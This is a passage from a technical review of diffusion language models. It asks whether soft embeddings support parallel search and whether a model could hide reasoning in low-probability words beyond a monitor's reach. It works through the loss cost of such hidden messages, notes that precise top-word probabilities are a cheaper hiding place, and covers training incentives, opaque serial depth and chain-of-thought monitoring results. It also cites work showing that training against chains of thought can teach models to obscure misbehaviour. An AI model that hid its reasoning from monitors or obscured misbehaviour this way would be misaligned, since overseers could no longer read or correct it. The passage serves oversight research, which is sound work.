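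So they also tested equally weighted mixtures of random words on a smaller model, Pythia-1B. The entropy of its logit-lens predictions fell sharply in the last layers, however many words were in the mixture. The entropy stayed high when the model had random weights instead of trained ones. The fall grew larger during training, so they conclude that learning to predict the next word makes a model concentrate its prediction on one word.

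These models were not trained on soft embeddings, whereas DiffusionGemma and TESS 2 learned to use their own previous predictions. The results therefore don't show that diffusion models also ignore second choices. *CoTS* (2026) reports that repeatedly feeding soft embeddings to a model that wasn't trained on them can make its text unstable or repetitive. Its remedy is to blend the soft embedding with a sampled word, which resembles the two inputs DiffusionGemma receives.

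### Searching a graph in superposition

The strongest case for parallel computation comes from small models trained for the purpose. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies Coconut, a method that feeds a network's final activations back as its next input. These vectors aren't vocabulary distributions, but in the paper's proof each one is a sum of token embeddings.

The task is to decide which of two points in a network of one-way links can be reached from a starting point. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, and the question is whether A leads to E or F. The proof builds a two-layer transformer that works as follows:

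1. The first layer copies the start and end of each link onto a marker for that link.
2. The second layer finds every link that starts from a point in the current vector, and adds the ends of those links to it.
3. A filter removes weak entries and gives the remaining ones equal weight.

After $c$ steps, the vector is

$$h_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c} u_v,$$

where $V_c$ is the set of points reachable in at most $c$ steps and $u_v$ is the embedding of point $v$. In the example, the vector starts as A alone. After one step it holds A, B and C with weights of 0.58, and after two steps it holds A to E with weights of 0.45. The model then chooses E because F is missing. A softmax state with equal probabilities on the same points would produce a soft embedding in exactly the same direction, so a vocabulary distribution could carry this search too.

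The number of steps is at most the length of the longest route the search must cover. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes one word at a time needs on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ points, but Zhu and colleagues haven't proved that a faster method is impossible.

They also trained a two-layer model on such a task, and it was almost always right. The same network with an ordinary chain of thought solved about 75 per cent of the problems, and a 12-layer version solved 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At the first step, links from reachable points received an average attention score of 2.12, and other links received 0.04. By the fourth step those scores were 0.29 and 0.12, but links on the best route received 2.23. The model's attention therefore shifted towards the best route as the search went on, although some weight remained on other routes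 that its training examples had never shown.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that this ability depends on how training begins. They measured accuracy on similar problems before and after removing Coconut's intermediate vectors.

| Model | Starting point | With vectors (per cent) | Without vectors (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Pretrained on text | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | Pretrained on text | 93.3 | 92.3 |
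| SmolLM2-1.7B | Pretrained on text | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 layers | Random weights | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| 8 layers | Random weights | 95.2 | 53.0 |
| 12 layers | Random weights | 91.2 | 34.1 |

The pretrained GPT-2 ranked the final answer first from the first step, so it seems to have computed it while processing the question and then copied it through the later steps. The models trained from random weights needed the vectors and gave weight to several possible next points. However, two of their scores without vectors are far below 50 per cent, so removing the vectors may have disrupted the models in other ways.

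Width mattered more than depth. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with 2 layers and 768-dimensional embeddings scored 96.0 per cent, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions scored 72.4 per cent. This fits Zhu and colleagues' proof, which places all token embeddings at right angles to one another and so needs at least as many dimensions as tokens. DiffusionGemma has far fewer dimensions than tokens, so the words in a large mixture would interfere somewhat with one another.

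### Parallel computation or uncertainty carried forward?

A network can carry uncertainty forward by keeping several candidates and later picking one, or it can compute in parallel by deriving something new from each candidate before picking. The palindrome and the square numbers fit the description of carrying uncertainty forward, and the graph search fits that of parallel computation. The letter shift also looks like parallel computation, but only for one simple operation and only after an intervention.

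*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) suggests another possibility in its comparison of two ways a network could combine the candidates in a soft embedding. An additive mixture averages the predictions each candidate would produce alone, while a multiplicative mixture multiplies them and rescales the result. The table uses invented numbers for the word after an even mixture of "New" and "Los". Its multiplicative values are the square roots of the products, rescaled.

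| Next word | After "New" | After "Los" | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.34 |
| Angeles | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.455 | 0.34 |
| and | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.090 | 0.32 |

In all four models tested, the predictions were closer to the multiplicative mixture, which favours words that suit every candidate. If a network followed each candidate separately and kept both results, its predictions would match the additive column instead. A second choice in these models affects the next prediction, but more as an extra constraint than as a separate line of reasoning.

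DiffusionGemma and TESS 2 may share the tendency to commit to one word, since both started as autoregressive models, although training on their own predictions could have weakened it. DiffusionGemma's falling temperature also sharpens its distributions, which works against parallel search. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes a proof that high certainty helps a model carry out steps precisely but inhibits exploration.

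A direct test would replace each soft embedding with the embedding of one word drawn at random from the same distribution, and repeat the run many times. If the soft embedding only carries uncertainty forward, the repeated runs, taken together, should reach the same answers about as often as runs with the soft embedding. On a graph problem with many branches, a model that searches in parallel should find the answer in fewer steps than runs that follow one branch at a time.

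## Could a model hide reasoning in low-probability words?

A model could hide reasoning in low-probability words, the tail of its distribution, only if the tail has room for a message, training leads the model to put one there, and a monitor misses it. SSD-LM's usual sampler discards the tail at every step, so the question applies to SSD-2, to the hybrid DiffusionGemma, and to TESS and TESS 2 if they feed back raw predictions. In those models, a soft embedding could hold hundreds of times as much information as a single token, but using this room makes the model's predictions less accurate.

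### What a message would cost

Suppose a network has learned the correct probabilities for one position, and its tail holds a total probability of $d$. To send a message, it rearranges the tail and leaves the top words alone. Let $q$ be the correct distribution within the tail, rescaled to add up to 1, and let $r$ be the rearranged one. The average cross-entropy loss then rises by

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tail}} d\,q_i \ln\frac{d\,q_i}{d\,r_i} \;=\; d \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tail}} q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{r_i}.$$

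The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly $r$ approximates $q$. Its unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.

For example, the network could divide the tail into two equally likely groups of words, then make one group more likely to signal "yes" and the other more likely to signal "no". A shift from 50:50 to 96.5:3.5 is a divergence of 1 nat. If the tail has a total probability of 0.01, this shift adds 0.01 nats to the average loss. The average loss for "She drank her ___" is 0.91 nats when the network's probabilities are correct, so the message would increase it by about 1 per cent.

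The same factor $d$ weakens the message. The next soft embedding changes by

$$d\,(\bar e_r - \bar e_q),$$

where $\bar e_q$ and $\bar e_r$ are the average embeddings of the tail before and after the rearrangement. A tail ten times smaller makes the message ten times cheaper, but it also makes the change in the embedding ten times smaller. In TESS, which averages the prediction with a noisy distribution, the noise stays the same size while the message shrinks.

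In DiffusionGemma, the falling temperature raises the loss needed to send a given signal through unlikely words, because the loss applies to the network's original prediction but the soft embedding comes from the sharpened one. In the earlier example with 346 unlikely words, the tail holds 0.346 of the probability in the original prediction but only about 0.034 in the sharpened one by step 12.

Hiding information in the tail also increases the loss more than hiding it in the exact probabilities of the likely words. The table shows the added loss from moving 0.003 of probability in each of three ways.

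| Where the probability moves | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| From "tea", at 0.654, to all the other words in proportion | 0.00002 |
| Between two equal halves of a tail of 0.1 | 0.00018 |
| Between two equal halves of a tail of 0.01 | 0.0022 |

The penalty for changing the probability of "tea" from 0.654 to 0.651 is about 110 times smaller than the penalty for moving the same amount of probability within a tail of 0.01. A network under pressure to hide information might therefore use the third decimal place of its top word's probability before it used the tail. Someone who reads a list of top words without precise probabilities would miss information hidden in either place.

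### What training rewards

Cross-entropy rewards correct probabilities, so training pushes against any rearrangement of them, however little it raises the loss. A message could still be worthwhile if it improved the next prediction by more than it worsened the current one, but training would have to account for that improvement.

In TESS it doesn't, because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compute the previous prediction "with gradients detached". The gradient tells the training procedure how to change each weight to reduce the loss. For two passes of the network, the part that would teach the first pass to help the second is

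$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_2}\,\frac{\partial c_2}{\partial h_1},$$

where $L$ is the loss on the second prediction, $h_1$ is the output of the first pass and $c_2$ is the input that the second pass receives from it. Detaching sets this product to zero, so training treats the earlier prediction as a fixed input. The network learns to read its previous prediction, but it doesn't learn to write predictions that are more useful to read.

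The tail of the first prediction could still contain a useful pattern by accident, and the second pass can learn to use it. Both passes share the same weights, so an update to the second also changes the first, but the gradient does not steer that change towards a clearer message.

Blocking the gradient is common. SSD-2 does it. *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026), whose design is close to DiffusionGemma's, does too, running two passes at every training step and updating the weights only through the second. The two continuous diffusion models in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) and *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) add an earlier prediction for about a quarter of their training examples, and also block the gradient through the pass that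 produced it.

According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the public fine-tuning toolkit for DiffusionGemma gives half of the training examples a soft embedding from a previous pass. The main account of the training doesn't make clear whether the gradient flows through that pass.

### When a step could learn to write for the next

Removing the block is one way to create pressure for hidden messages. Deschenaux, Ilieva and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Loopholing All the Way* with LAW, a model that starts from random tokens and passes only soft embeddings until the last step. LAW's training usually runs two passes and applies the loss only to the second. Without the block, the first pass learns to produce states that help the second, and nothing in those two-pass updates requires the first prediction itself to be accurate. A private code could develop under these conditions.

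The change lowered LAW's accuracy on GSM8K from 42.2 to 20.2 per cent. The experiment did not measure readability, so the states may or may not have become harder to interpret. Two other models, Relay and PUMBA, pass on the network's internal activations instead of soft embeddings. Deschenaux and colleagues note that these models perform better when the gradient flows between steps, so some developers may have a practical reason to remove the block.

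Reinforcement learning could also create this pressure, because it rewards the final result of a run rather than the accuracy of each prediction. DiffusionGemma had a reinforcement learning stage after its cross-entropy training. The model generated complete runs, and the updates raised its reward on tasks such as mathematics and coding while reducing the number of steps it needed.

Whether this encourages the model to put messages in low-probability words depends on how the update works. Reinforcement learning usually makes the tokens sampled in successful runs more probable. DiffusionGemma's sampler draws tokens at random, but it calculates the soft embedding directly from the distribution. A reward would train the model to put messages in the soft embedding only if the update also followed the gradient through that calculation. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* outlines the method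 but doesn't specify whether the update does this.

The same stage also systematically lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, which shrank the tail of low-probability words. It raised the average score on two difficult benchmarks by 10 points and the number of tokens produced per pass from 5 to nearly 20. Training for speed may therefore leave less room for a hidden message, even though rewards increase the incentive to send one.

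The evidence that training pressure can lead models to hide their reasoning comes mainly from written chains of thought. Engels and colleagues cite two works, neither of which is about vocabulary distributions. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues warned that attempts to train away signs of misbehaviour can teach a model to obscure them. In a 2026 post, Alex Mallen and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that Anthropic had repeatedly trained against its models' chains of thought by accident.

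Deliberately training a model to hide reasoning in low-probability words would probably work. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* cites proofs that an ordinary transformer can hide undetectable messages in its text, and predicts that fine-tuning a model to do this would eventually succeed. A soft embedding can carry more information than text, so there is little reason to expect hiding messages there to be harder. Engels and colleagues suggest fine-tuning DiffusionGemma to reason strategically between denoising steps and keep that reasoning out of its answer. Researchers could then test which monitoring methods detect the hidden reasoning.

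### How much computation could go unread

A long calculation that never appears as text is a bigger concern than a message of one or two bits. Opaque serial depth puts an upper limit on the number of serial steps in such a calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the model as a circuit in which each operation on one or two numbers counts as one step, and operations that can run in parallel together count as one step. The depth is the number of steps on the longest path between two points that a human can read, such as the prompt and the finished text.

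Adding up $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. The sum over 262,144 tokens in DiffusionGemma's soft embedding therefore contributes 18 steps. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9, with 2 steps from the first hidden layer, 4 from the second and 3 from the output.

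Engels and colleagues ran this calculation with an automatic tool, for texts of about 256,000 tokens. The table adds an estimate for 12 steps, a typical run for DiffusionGemma. The estimate assumes that every step after the first adds the same amount. Their two bounds for DiffusionGemma differ by 584,445, or 12,435 for each of the 47 extra steps.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
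|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the states | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable states, 12 steps (estimate) | 160,356 | 7.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable states, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

These bounds are loose. Gemma 4 31B is larger than the 26B model, but its bound is only 13,750, partly because the tool counts a sorting operation in the 26B model that doesn't really lengthen its computation. The measure also describes the depth a design permits rather than how much of it a trained model uses, so DiffusionGemma could have 28.6 times the depth of Gemma 4 and use almost none of it.

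The measure treats each state as either readable or not, and the gap between 1.1 and 28.6 depends entirely on that classification. If people can understand the top eight words but the tail still affects the next step, a path through the tail remains and the bound is 608,016 again. Truncation removes that path, so 1.1 strictly applies only to the truncated model, and only if people can read the remaining words and probabilities.

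The question matters more for simplex diffusion proper because it takes many steps. SSD-LM uses 1,000 or more, but a record of its chosen tokens breaks the path of unreadable computation at every step. TESS 2 normally uses 100 steps, and if it feeds back raw predictions that nobody can read, its longest unreadable path runs through all 100.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging whether a state is readable by testing whether people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or by asking what training optimised it to do. A state trained to imitate human text should mean roughly what humans would take it to mean, unless other incentives are strong. DiffusionGemma's predicted distribution does fairly well on this second test because cross-entropy training on text shaped it directly, but the model's reinforcement learning stage weakens the argument by an unknown amount.

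### What the monitoring tests found

Engels and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell what DiffusionGemma was doing. They used the public part of a test set that Melody Guan and colleagues published in 2025, in which another language model reads a response and answers a question about it. The tests are of three kinds:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model's answer changes, the monitor has to infer the reason from the response.
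- **Process.** The model solves a problem that requires one of a few known theorems, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model used one of them.
- **Outcome.** The researchers make honest success impossible, for example by removing the image from a question about a chart. The monitor looks for signs that the model is lying about having finished the task.

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were similarly monitorable, but only six of the twelve datasets allowed a comparison. Engels and colleagues left out five intervention datasets because at least one model didn't respond enough to the change in the prompt, and the only outcome dataset because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. The results therefore include no case in which a monitor had to catch DiffusionGemma lying about a task.

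DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every test. Longer chains are generally easier to monitor, so this should have put DiffusionGemma at a disadvantage in the comparison. The researchers couldn't correct for the difference because developers can't set the length of either model's reasoning.

On the other hand, the responses filled many canvases, and only finished text passes from one canvas to the next. Across seven benchmarks in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, DiffusionGemma's answers averaged 4,001 tokens with reasoning turned on, or about 16 canvases. Any long argument therefore had to pass through ordinary text many times, much as it does in an autoregressive model. Engels and colleagues warn that monitoring may work less well within a single canvas, and propose new tests with fewer than 256 tokens of reasoning.

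That warning matters even more for TESS and TESS 2, which have no such point where they must turn their reasoning into text before continuing. The DiffusionGemma result is weak evidence about them.

The monitor also read only the finished responses, not the states between steps, so the test can't detect a message in the tail. It can only show whether the final text still contains the information a monitor needs. The scores should fall if reasoning in the tail replaced reasoning in the text, but they might not if it only supplemented it.

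Engels and colleagues suggest also giving monitors the top intermediate words. With 12 steps and eight words per position at each step, a 4,000-token answer would give the monitor 384,000 intermediate words to read, although a probability threshold would remove most of them.

A developer could also erase messages without detecting them. Since truncation didn't lower DiffusionGemma's benchmark scores, the developer could leave it on permanently, which would erase anything encoded in the order of the words below the cut. If the model still worked with rounded probabilities, the developer could also round those of the remaining words, which would remove much of the capacity to hide messages in their decimal places.

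### Reading the states without understanding the process

Even if the low-probability words contain no hidden messages and every state is readable, a monitor could still misunderstand how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, which is whether people can understand snapshots of a model's computation, from algorithmic transparency, which is whether people can use those snapshots to reconstruct the process that led to the output.

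In an autoregressive model, each word can depend only on the words before it, so the order of the text limits the possible explanations for each word. In a diffusion model, any word on the canvas can influence any other, and the direction of influence can change from one step to the next.

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a Python function that finds a particular run of numbers in a list. The model first wrote the function's name and the markers around the code, then the main loop, and only then the variables and comments that come earlier in the function. A person reading the finished code from top to bottom would see the variables first and might assume the model had planned the loop around them.

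Written reasoning can mislead in the same way. The researchers who repeated the truncation experiment replaced parts of DiffusionGemma's reasoning with random tokens and checked whether its answer changed. On easier problems the answer usually stayed the same, and the model often settled it before the reasoning. On problems where the reasoning mattered, the answer tended to settle after the reasoning. The finished responses can look the same, but when the answer settles first, the reasoning may be a justification written afterwards. Even if a monitor could read every word at every step, it would still need to know the order in which the words settled.

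In both the "Gold" and letter-shift examples, a reader could find the relevant words in the record but still had to work out how they affected the result.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues anticipated this limitation. They note that a chain of thought often spells out the reasoning because models imitate how people write, and that text diffusion models may lose this property even if their opaque serial depth is low. Engels and colleagues consider DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than comparable autoregressive models, but say the order of its predictions still offers some insight into how it assembles an answer.

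### What the reassurance rests on

Engels and colleagues call their findings reassuring at face value. They also argue that pretraining gives models a strong tendency to reason in natural language, and that it would probably take a lot of further training pressure to remove it.

Engels and colleagues also say that these results may not last. The findings depend on a design that builds the passed vector from token embeddings, and on how Google DeepMind trained this model. Larger canvases would allow more reasoning before any text becomes final, and much more reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the states harder to read. They also caution that someone who calls a translated vector "interpretable" is more likely to mistake deceptive reasoning for harmless reasoning than someone who reads an ordinary chain of thought.

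Their confidence applies even less to models such as Coconut and CODI, which pass on internal vectors that need not be mixtures of word embeddings, so a reader has no list of words and probabilities to examine. There may also be a practical reason to keep the mixtures. When Deschenaux and colleagues replaced LAW's soft embeddings with the network's internal activations, its score on GSM8K fell from 35.8 per cent to below 1.5 per cent. But LAW has no other input between steps, and models that pass activations alongside ordinary tokens don't show this drop.
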